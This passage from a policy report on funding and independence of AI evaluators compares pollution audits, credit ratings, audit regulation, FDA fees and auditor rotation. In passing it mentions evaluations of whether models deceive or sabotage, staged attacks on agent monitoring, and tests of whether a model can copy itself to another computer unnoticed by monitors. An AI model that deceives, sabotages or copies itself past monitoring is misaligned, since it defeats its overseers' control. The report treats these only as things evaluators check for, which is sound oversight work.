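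A Gujarat team with 15 factories made 45 visits a year. If the colleges back-checked a fifth of them, the team could expect about nine back-checks a year. At the same rate, an AI evaluator completing five large evaluations a year would expect only one, and would have a 33% chance of having none. A back-checking scheme for AI should therefore cover most major evaluations, which is affordable only because there are so few.

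Better reports led to cleaner factories because the regulator punished the worst polluters. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025. A former head of one board pointed out that auditors' information achieves little until the authorities act on it. An AI developer may respond to bad publicity, but bad publicity is easier to ignore than a regulator's threat to cut off the electricity.

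### AI evaluations that a second team could repeat

AI models are easier to back-check than factories in one respect, because a saved version of a model stays the same while pollution changes from day to day. How hard a model is to back-check depends on what the evaluator was trying to find out.

| What the evaluator judged | How to back-check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of a model that anyone can download | Run the same file on the same tasks | Teams differ in how well they draw out a model's abilities |
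| Abilities of a model available only online | Repeat the test on the same version within days | The developer may change or withdraw it |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Test a saved copy | The developer must agree, or a law must require it |
| Whether a model deceived or sabotaged | Grade a random sample of the same transcripts without seeing the first grades | Transcripts may contain confidential material |
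| How well a company monitors its agents | Stage the same attacks again | The company may have repaired the weaknesses |
| The overall risk of a catastrophe | Ask for a second opinion | There is nothing to measure |

Outsiders could back-check tests of downloadable models such as gpt-oss today without anyone's permission. For online models, the first team would need to record the exact version, the questions, the software around the model and the amount of computing used. Epoch AI's lower score for o3 proved little about OpenAI's own test because conditions like these differed between the two tests.

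A back-check must also allow for chance. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model answered 40% of 200 virology questions correctly, and a second team gets 43%. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so this difference means little. A second result of 55% would need an explanation, though the cause might be better software rather than dishonesty by the first team.

A contract or a law could require the developer to keep a copy of an unreleased model and let a second team, chosen by somebody else, test it. Another group could also back-check METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack by reading a random sample of the transcripts, if OpenAI preserved them and allowed access. Tests of monitoring are harder to back-check, because a developer should fix a dangerous flaw quickly. The second team could work at the same time as the first, or attack a preserved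 copy of the old system.

Paying evaluators for accuracy would be reasonable where a second team can measure the same thing. Gujarat's scoring formula averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the repeat measurements across several pollutants, so an auditor could understate one pollutant and offset it by overstating another. A formula for AI should count missed dangers and false alarms separately. It should not reward agreement on the overall risk of a catastrophe, since evaluators could then earn more by guessing what their colleagues would write.

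Evaluators can still make such a judgement easier to check by breaking it into smaller claims. For example, they can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and whether a monitoring system catches it when it tries. Two teams could then judge the overall risk separately, each publishing its opinion before seeing the other's. But if both rely on the same answers from the developer's staff, they may agree and both be wrong.

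## Rating agencies, regulators' fees and pooled funds

The Gujarat experiment changed four rules at once, so it can't show how much depended on who paid the auditors. The history of credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment, because one rating agency changed its source of income while its main rival did not. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. At Standard & Poor's (S&P), grades run from AAA, the safest, to D, for borrowers that have already defaulted. A company that borrows by selling bonds wants a high grade so it can pay less interest, while the investors who buy the bonds mostly want an accurate grade.

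### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but this became harder when cheap photocopying let investors share them. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared how the two agencies rated the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

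When only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

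A change in the economy probably doesn't explain why S&P caught up with Moody's, because it should have affected both agencies. S&P also raised its ratings only where it could expect higher fees or where the borrower had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect if payment was the cause. But this was a single event at one agency, and S&P may have changed other practices that summer.

The effect was real but small, much smaller than the false reporting in Gujarat, perhaps because rating agencies also had reputations to protect. By analogy, a developer's fee seems more likely to lead an evaluator to change "moderate risk" to "low risk" in an unclear case than to hide a glaring fault. Readers could not detect a shift that small in a single report. Jiang and colleagues detected the one in bond ratings only because two agencies had graded the same bonds.

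Charging the users of a rating creates a different bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher interest. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets these investors earn the higher interest without holding the extra capital. A bank that has already built its services on an AI model and needs an evaluation to satisfy its own regulator might also welcome a generous one. Charging large customers for AI evaluations would therefore be an imperfect solution too.

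### When a third agency grew

Fitch was a minor competitor to Moody's and S&P until the late 1990s. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this variation, in data from 1995 to 2006, to test whether Moody's and S&P rated differently where they faced more competition.

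Moody's and S&P gave higher grades where Fitch's share was larger, and their grades were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn adjusted for fixed differences between companies and for changes in the companies' accounts, the proportion fell to one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

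Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, when Fitch had a small share of the industry's ratings, companies that S&P had graded as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it had graded as safe. When Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn suggested that competition had reduced the future profits that an agency protects by being accurate. They thought this more likely than borrowers shopping around for the most lenient agency, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the borrower paid, so a company couldn't avoid their grades.

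Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after adjusting for hidden differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had tried to deal with this problem, for example by predicting Fitch's later growth from its position in 1995, but such methods depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

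The effect of competition may also depend on who the competitor is. A study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ones after DBRS, another agency, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to win business with generous ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative after a second agency entered the market. Competition between raters doesn't guarantee accuracy, but the evidence that it does harm is mixed.

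AI developers can shop for favorable evaluations more easily than companies can shop for favorable bond ratings. Moody's can rate a company from its published accounts, but an evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. A closer comparison is *structured products*, which are bundles of mortgages or other loans that banks divide into slices and sell. An agency needs the seller's private data to rate these, so the seller can avoid a rating by withholding the data. Adding more evaluators may therefore make leniency more tempting if developers keep choosing their evaluators, but it would be a clear benefit if somebody else chose them.

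### The plan to assign rating agencies

The United States came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from the sellers of structured products. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of these products, almost a third of which had held its top grade, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Bond Rating Agencies* (2021), a staff memo. Losses on the products contributed to the financial crisis. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis. Under the amendment, a board would assign an agency to give each product its first rating, according to HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals*.

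The amendment never took effect. Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, writes that an outcry from the rating industry led to its removal. Congress instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the matter. The final law, in the U.S. Code (2010), requires the SEC to adopt Franken's system unless it finds a better alternative, but only as far as the SEC judges new rules necessary or appropriate. The law sets no deadline for that decision.

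In December 2012, the SEC published a report that, according to the law firm Orrick, compared an assignment system with changes to an existing programme and other ways of paying the agencies, and recommended a roundtable. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013. In 2021, the House Financial Services Committee noted that the SEC had taken no action on the payment system since 2013, although an advisory committee had suggested reforms in 2020. A new bill drafted in 2021 to create an assignment board did not become law.

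The SEC had serious objections. A seller could accept the assigned rating and then buy a more flattering one to show investors, and some agencies might refuse to join. An AI developer could similarly accept an assigned evaluator's report and then commission a friendlier one. This tactic would be less useful if a rule required the assigned report to accompany any other evaluation the developer advertises.

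Evaluators can also defeat a reform themselves, as rating agencies did in 2010. Dodd-Frank made the agencies legally liable for errors in ratings that sellers quoted in official sale documents. Several large agencies then refused to let sellers quote their ratings. SEC rules required sellers of many loan-backed securities to include ratings, so new sales of these securities stopped until the SEC agreed not to enforce the requirement. A law that made AI evaluators liable for mistakes could have the same result while there are so few evaluators, especially if developers needed an evaluation to release a model.

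This history shows that a reform can easily lapse if it depends on a regulator's further decision, though it doesn't show whether central assignment would have improved ratings. A law creating a fund for AI evaluation could prevent such a lapse by specifying an assignment system that takes effect on a fixed date unless the regulator has adopted another.

### A compulsory fee for the audit regulator

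After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Listed companies pay most of its costs through a compulsory fee, set roughly in proportion to their market value, and securities brokers pay the rest. The SEC approves the budget, including fees of about $375 million for 2025. A company can't punish the board by refusing to pay, because its auditor is not allowed to sign a clean opinion on its accounts while a fee is overdue.

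The fee pays only for the inspectors. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the original conflict of interest remains, but someone independent checks the results. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This nonprofit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Anthropic could then keep paying Accenture, but a separate body would check Accenture's work. This would be one way to organise the back-checks that worked in Gujarat.

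Some foreign governments used to keep PCAOB inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used this difference to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Those the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

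A secure income did not protect the board from other kinds of influence. Between 2015 and 2017, the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The lists came from board employees, including some who had moved to KPMG. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and other misconduct. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate did not adopt the plan. A fund for AI evaluation would need rules on job changes and confidentiality, and a legislature could still close it.

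### Drug makers' fees and the regulator's deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale in the United States, has collected fees from drug makers since 1992. Before then, it was short of staff, and companies and patients complained that its reviews took too long. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application that included clinical data. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the FDA doesn't lose the money by refusing.

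In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to complete most reviews by fixed deadlines, at first 12 months for an ordinary application. For the first ten years, it could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. The law that authorises the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. No single company can withdraw its money from the FDA, but these negotiations give drug makers as a group regular influence over how it works.

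Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that the FDA made many of its approvals in the last weeks before its review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's strongest safety warning.

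The first figure is very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. The data were compatible with anything from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers corrected it. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which could explain part of the pattern, but the comparison group included drugs whose reviews took even longer and ran past the deadline.

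The fees also bought faster reviews, which help patients when the drug is good, so the deadlines were not necessarily a mistake. But they show how payers can regain influence over a regulator without choosing its staff or paying for a particular answer. If a pooled fund for AI promised tests would finish before a model's planned release, evaluators would face the same hurry that METR complained of when it tested o3, even though no developer paid them directly. If the fund could pay only for tests before release, it couldn't support studies of what developers do with their internal models. It would be safer to let evaluators publish assessments clearly marked as unfinished, and to give the fund an income that doesn't need the developers' agreement every few years.

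### The AI Safety Fund

The closest thing AI has had to a common pool is the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, and from four philanthropic donors. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists the philanthropic donors as Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the McGovern and Packard foundations.

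The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, at first ran the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund independently. The Forum has managed the fund itself since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund has made two rounds of grants and plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles in safety and security research. It chose the grants announced in December 2025 from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

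The grants have produced useful tests. They helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, and OpenAI later used the test on GPT-5. But paying for the design of a test is different from paying someone to judge a developer. A researcher with a grant still has to ask the developer for access to an unreleased model, and the developer has no obligation to use the test or publish the result.

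The change of manager weakened the fund's independence, because an association of AI developers now runs a fund that those developers helped pay for. There is no public evidence that this has biased a grant. The change happened because an outside organisation closed, and developers did not have to force anyone out. A larger fund should settle in advance who takes over if its manager fails, and should rule out the industry's own association.

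The fund is also small. METR alone received promises of about seven times as much in six months.

### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a much larger pool. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which goes mostly to data centres and the chips inside them. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and would both choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would have to meet published standards and rotate, and they would have a protected way to report interference.

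In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each. That gives contributions of $9.5 million to $50 million per company, which they compared to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Spending has grown quickly since, and the last three rows of the table use the plans companies announced in early 2026.

| Company | Capital spending | Contribution at 0.05% |
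|---|---|---|
| Lower figure from 2025 | $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| Upper figure from 2025 | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Meta, 2026 plan | $115–135 billion | $57.5–67.5 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), 2026 plan | $175–185 billion | $87.5–92.5 million |
| Amazon, 2026 plan | about $200 billion | about $100 million |

Together, these three companies would pay $245 million to $260 million a year. This is an upper limit, because their plans include things unrelated to general-purpose AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

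A bigger problem with the formula is that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from other companies, and rent doesn't count as capital spending. Two of the developers whose models most need evaluation could therefore pay very little, while the companies they rent from pay a lot. A better formula would charge whoever uses the computing power, owned or rented, to develop AI. At the same rate, a developer that rented $20 billion of computing a year would contribute $10 million.

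Even the 2025 amounts would pay for many assessments. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. If a year of such work costs $500,000 (an invented but generous figure), the assessment cost about $265,000, excluding computing. A contribution of $50 million would pay for almost 190 of them. There are far too few qualified evaluators to carry out that many, so a fund might do more good in its first few years by training new ones. Dyess suggested a similar fund for credit ratings, to help small agencies gain the experience they would need to compete with the largest three.

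The contributions Koivula and Tlaie propose would be voluntary at first, which creates a new way to put pressure on evaluators. Suppose four developers each give $50 million a year, and the fund splits the money equally among ten evaluators, giving each $20 million. One evaluator publishes a harsh report on a developer, and that developer leaves the fund. Every evaluator then loses $5 million, so the other nine, which had nothing to do with the report, would have a reason to urge the tenth to be gentler next time. A compulsory fee like the PCAOB's would remove that reason.

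Koivula and Tlaie take their model from Germany, where more than 20 businesspeople founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and many other products. The precedent shows that an industry can set up its own inspectors without waiting for a law. But AI developers have less reason than boiler owners to pay for strict inspection, because an explosion could destroy the owner's factory, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model might fall on people outside the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now select the outsiders who assess them.

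### Donors and insurers

Philanthropy already pays for much of the work that a pool would cover, and METR's record suggests that donors can support frank criticism. But donors' money may depend on the success of the AI industry. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, whose contractor helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, and a further $40 billion a year in philanthropic money depends on two companies going public.

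If donors are waiting to sell shares in an AI company, an evaluator's report that lowers the share price also reduces what they can give. This is a problem even if the donors threaten no one and sincerely want the report. There is no public sign that it has changed an evaluator's findings. A pool financed by capital spending would have a milder version of the same problem, since its income would fall if the industry shrank.

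In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that evaluators, donors and developers are connected through people as well as money. He cites, for example, Page Hedley, who heads the AI organisation Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Such careers are common in a small field and can give evaluators useful knowledge. A new source of money wouldn't remove these personal ties, so evaluators would still need conflict-of-interest rules for individual staff.

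Yang (2026) reported in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* that in October 2026 a nonprofit called SFC offered prizes of $5 million to $20 million for inspections in which an independent supervisor hires one AI developer to help examine another. Tallinn, a donor, promised at least $5 million. A rival developer has the computing power and experts that most evaluators lack, and little reason to be lenient. But it could also benefit from exaggerating faults or learning secrets, so much would depend on the supervisor. The developer under inspection also has to agree.

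Insurers have a more direct financial interest in accuracy. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks charges too little and loses money on claims. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer much lower premiums to developers that undergo credible evaluation. But this interest extends only to losses the policy covers. An insurer has little reason to investigate the risk of a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it, or of harm for which no court would hold the developer liable. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance would need stronger liability laws to work.

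Insurers are not yet sure they want to cover AI, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude its risks from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks. An insurer might also keep an evaluation to itself, since it needs the results only to set a price. A contractual right to publish would therefore matter as much when an insurer pays the evaluator as when a developer does.

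### What pooled money leaves to the developer

A developer could still refuse access, restrict the scope of an evaluation or redact the report, no matter who paid the evaluator. An evaluator with guaranteed funding could survive a refusal, but it could not report on systems it had no access to.

The two working pools avoid this problem because the law gives both regulators powers as well as money. A drug maker can't sell a new medicine until it submits its data to the FDA, and an audit firm can't audit listed American companies unless it registers with the PCAOB and accepts inspection. A fund for AI evaluation that lacked similar powers would be more like the Franken plan without its assignment board, because sellers could still decide who saw their private data.

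A voluntary fund could still pay for repeated tests of released models, including rechecks of evaluations that developers had bought. It could also support evaluators for a fixed period after a developer shut them out, which would help them keep their staff while they looked for other work.

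## Rules that force auditors and inspectors to rotate

A pooled fund changes who pays an evaluator, but the same people could still spend years in the same developer's offices and gradually come to share its point of view. Accounting and banking regulators use rotation to try to limit this. Some rules require the whole audit firm to leave, while others require a change of only the partner (the senior accountant in charge of the audit) or an inspector who works on site.

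Replacing the audit partner breaks up personal ties, but the firm keeps the client and still has a reason to please it. Replacing the firm also ends the business relationship, but the new firm lacks most of what the old firm's staff had learned about the client.

| Rule | Who must leave | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, since 1975 | Audit firm | Nine years, in three terms of three years |
| European Union, since 2016 | Audit firm | Usually ten years |
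| South Korea, 2006 to 2010 | Audit firm | Six years |
| United States, under a 2002 law | Lead and reviewing partners | Five years |
| US nuclear plants | Resident inspector | Seven years |

The European Union requires both audit partners and audit firms to rotate. American regulators considered adding firm rotation but decided against it (Pettinicchio, 2020, *Empirical evidence*). Opponents in the audit industry had support in Congress, where the House of Representatives passed a bill in July 2013 to stop the audit regulator from requiring firm rotation.

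### Changing the audit firm

Italy has the longest record of mandatory auditor rotation. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, examined fees and hours in Italian audits around forced changes of auditor. In their first year, new auditors worked 17% more hours than normal and charged 16% less. They later raised their fees by more than the discount. Departing auditors charged 7% extra in their final year, but there was no sign they worked less.

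Despite the extra hours, the quality of the audited profits was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. An earlier study from Bocconi University in Milan found a similar pattern in Italy, where the stock market regulator was more likely to caution audit firms in their first year with a company than in any other year, according to Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation*.

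This may be due to lost knowledge, but it may also be due to auditors' hopes of reappointment. Italian audit firms could be reappointed after their first and second terms, but not after their third. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) expected auditors to be more conservative in the third term, because an auditor who can't be reappointed has less reason to please the client. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, they found that auditors did take a more conservative view of clients' accounts in that term.

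If auditors improve because they learn, AI evaluators should stay for a long time. If they improve because they have stopped hoping for another term, a single non-renewable term would bring the benefit from the first day. Italian auditors gained experience and lost the hope of reappointment at the same time, so the data can't easily separate the two explanations. The extra hours in the first year suggest that learning explains at least part of the pattern.

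Neither study can show how Italian auditors would have behaved without the rule, since every firm had to leave by the ninth year. If auditors become too friendly only after 15 or 20 years, comparing the early and later years within those nine would not detect this.

*The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) compares audits in South Korea before and after companies had to replace their audit firms. It judges quality by the estimates in companies' profits, such as how many customers will never pay, because unusual estimates can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures. By this indirect measure, quality did not change significantly when rotation became mandatory. Audit fees rose, and both fees and audit hours also rose at companies that kept their auditors. Those auditors may have been preparing for a successor to look over their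 work, or something else may have changed in the Korean market at the time.

*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality* (Choi, Lim and Mali, 2017) found that audit quality in South Korea improved the longer an auditor stayed, and concluded that mandatory rotation had not had the desired effect. By then South Korea had dropped the rule after five years. That was a short trial, since the rule let auditors stay for six, but the results give little reason to regret the repeal.

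Reviews of the wider research reach similar conclusions. ICAS, a Scottish professional body for accountants, called the evidence on quality and independence inconclusive, although rotation may make auditors look more independent. Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015) wrote in *The audit mandatory rotation rule* that researchers had not been able to prove that the benefits outweigh the costs. Accountants have a stake in this question because rotation takes away their clients, and an institute of the audit firm EY published the second review. But the Italian and Korean results don't depend on the reviewers' opinions.

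Even making auditors look more independent may not require changing firms. *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* describes an experiment in which non-professional investors' beliefs did not differ significantly between a rule that replaced the audit firm every five years and one that replaced only the partner.

### Changing the person in charge

The evidence for partner rotation is better. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied audits in China, where partners must leave a client after five years. They had data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's figures before publication. An adjustment is a more direct sign of a working audit than an unusual estimate, because it means the auditor found a problem and the company corrected it.

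Audit adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase in the new partner's first year may simply reflect a fresh look at the accounts. The departing partner probably made more adjustments because they expected a successor to find any remaining errors. A fixed departure date can therefore improve a partner's work before they leave.

Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, also found that audit quality improved in the three years after 273 Chinese companies changed audit partners, but not where a few large audit firms dominated the market. This might be discouraging for AI evaluation, which is also a concentrated field. But if the large audit firms already did careful work, rotation had little to improve, and the same would not necessarily be true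 of large AI evaluators.

### Rotation in the laboratory

Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) also tested rotation with volunteers in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*. The volunteers played managers and auditors under four sets of rules. One set required managers to change auditors after a time, another required them to keep an auditor for a time, a third imposed both requirements, and the last imposed neither.

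Auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in the manager's favour under the two sets of rules that required rotation. Under the rules that didn't require it, many managers chose to keep the same auditor for several periods, and the reports became more favourable. These managers also invested more, which was a benefit of the long relationships.

But a later experiment found that rotation made auditors less sceptical, according to the Isenberg School of Management, where one of the researchers teaches. IFAC, the international federation of accountants, describes the experiment as a game in which the auditor and the manager each had to guess what the other would do. A cheap audit was the auditor's best choice if the manager reported cautiously and the worst if the manager reported aggressively. The manager gained from aggressive reporting only if the audit was cheap.

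The two experiments measured different things, since an auditor can be willing to report a problem and still not look for it hard enough. Rotation might similarly make AI evaluators less tempted to leave out a fault they know about, while making it harder for them to find others.

### When two bank supervisors take turns

Rotation can also reveal how much a verdict depends on the examiner. American banks with a state charter have two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. A 1994 law let the two take turns examining a bank. They switch every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year, not to prevent friendships between supervisors and bankers.

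Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) recognized in *Inconsistent Regulators* that this arrangement was almost an experiment. Banks can normally pick a lenient supervisor by changing their charter, but here the schedule determined which supervisor examined them. A consistent difference between the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank therefore had to come from the supervisors.

The ratings run from 1, for a bank with few problems, to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades. They made 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse, which indicate real concern. On average, a bank's rating got worse after a federal examination and recovered after a state one, although both supervisors applied the same rules. The gap between federal and state ratings was largest for management quality, where examiners had the most discretion. An AI evaluator deciding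 whether a developer's safety practices are adequate has at least as much room for judgement.

Federal supervisors' harsher ratings were at least partly warranted. A bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if federal supervisors had been rating it more harshly than state ones. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues also found larger gaps in states where more banks failed, though they acknowledge that such patterns don't prove state leniency caused the failures.

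State supervisors were most lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about the local economy. They also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The evidence did not suggest that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. An AI evaluator could be lenient for similar reasons, such as wanting its country's AI industry to do well. Replacing it would help only if its successor cared less about the industry's success.

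Supervision was also weaker when two supervisors took turns than when they worked together. When banks moved from joint examinations to alternating ones, their ratings improved and they reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more lenient supervision, assuming that the stricter supervisor had prevailed in joint examinations. Two AI evaluators working together might likewise be stricter than the same two taking turns, but they would cost about twice as much.

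Some banks also prepared for the stricter federal examiners. Their reported profits and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before those examiners arrived. An AI developer that knew the rotation schedule could fix its monitoring shortly before a strict evaluator's term, or delay a risky change until a lenient evaluator took over.

Researchers could measure the leniency of state supervisors so clearly only because of the alternation, and they needed thousands of examinations over 15 years to do it. With four AI developers, a harsher verdict from a new evaluator could mean that the evaluator was stricter or that the developer's systems had become more dangerous. To tell which, the old and new evaluators would have to assess the same systems separately at the same time.

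### Cooling-off periods

Rotation may not stop a developer from influencing an evaluator's staff, because an employee who hopes to work for the developer later may be reluctant to annoy it. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before they accept pay from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff must wait a year before they take a senior financial post at a client.

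Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators mainly to stop them from carrying secrets to a developer's competitors. A year might be enough for that, because AI systems change quickly and much of what an evaluator knows would be out of date. A year's wait does less to protect independence. In an invented example, an evaluator expects to earn $300,000 a year more at a developer over the next five years. Waiting a year reduces the gain from $1.5 million to $1.2 million, which is still a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

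Little is known about how well these bars work. The bank study suggests that a longer one would not have made state supervisors less lenient, since hopes of a job did not explain their leniency. But the study covers only one kind of supervisor, and AI companies can offer much larger pay rises than a small local bank. The leak of inspection plans to KPMG shows that employees who leave an inspector for a firm it inspects can do harm even when nobody alleges that their earlier work was biased.

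A related rule makes audit partners wait before they return to a former client. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation*, a study of Chinese audits, found that partners who came back tended to treat those clients more favourably than other partners did, judging by how often they attached reservations to their opinions. Companies may have welcomed back the partners who had always been easy on them, so the waiting period may have had some effect even though it did not make the returning partners neutral.

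A bar also makes it harder for evaluators to hire. They already compete with developers for researchers, some of whom would refuse a job that kept them from working for the highest-paying employers for a year. A less restrictive rule would forbid evaluators' staff to discuss jobs with a developer they are assessing, and require them to report any offer.

### A rotation schedule for four developers

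Suppose a law made four developers each host an embedded evaluator and change it every two years, but only three organisations were qualified. At least one organisation would always have to cover two or more developers.

| Years | At A | At B | At C | At D | Evaluator with two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | X | Y | Z | X | X |
| 3–4 | Y | Z | X | Y | Y |
| 5–6 | Z | X | Y | Z | Z |

In year 7 the cycle starts again and X returns to A after four years away. If each team has six people, like METR's at Anthropic, the four teams need 24 people in total. X needs 12 people for the first two years and six for the next four. It could let half of them go in year 3 and hire again in year 7, but it would then lose much of their experience. If all three evaluators kept 12 people permanently, they would employ 36 people to fill 24 places.

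Rotation replaces a team that knows a developer's systems with one that has to learn them. Suppose a new team takes six months to do so and gets half as much done as usual during that time. It would lose the equivalent of three months of its 24-month term, or an eighth. Across all four teams, each changeover would lose six person-years of work. The share lost would fall to a sixteenth with a four-year term and rise to a quarter with a one-year term.

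Italian auditors seem to have needed three years, longer than the whole term in this schedule. Embedded evaluators should learn faster, because they are in the building every day, while an auditor comes mainly once a year. They also lose less by moving, since part of their knowledge would soon be obsolete anyway. But a team that has watched a monitoring system change for two years knows which repairs failed, and written notes may not pass all of that knowledge on to a successor.

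In year 3, X moves from A and D to their competitor C. If the same people make the move, all three developers may object that their secrets could leak. A one-year break between developers would reassure them, but X would then need still more staff.

**Few alternatives.** If a developer bought Z, the other two evaluators would swap places every two years. Even with three, each evaluator knows which of the others it will replace and which will replace it. They might compete to find what the others missed, or learn to go easy on each other. Someone other than the developers would also have to assign the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment.

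The schedule would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer. After six years, every evaluator would have worked inside at least three developers, and none could lose more than two years of access by offending one of them. Evaluators would find it hard to arrange access to that many developers by themselves.

### Rotating people, or asking colleagues to check

The Chinese evidence favours a smaller change, in which the evaluator stays and its people rotate. If two of a team's six members left each year, each would serve three years, and four would always have at least a year's experience. With the same assumptions about learning, the four teams would lose two person-years of work a year, compared with three under the two-year schedule. The real loss would probably be smaller, since newcomers could learn from colleagues. Rotating staff would limit personal ties, but the organisation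 would still want to keep its access.

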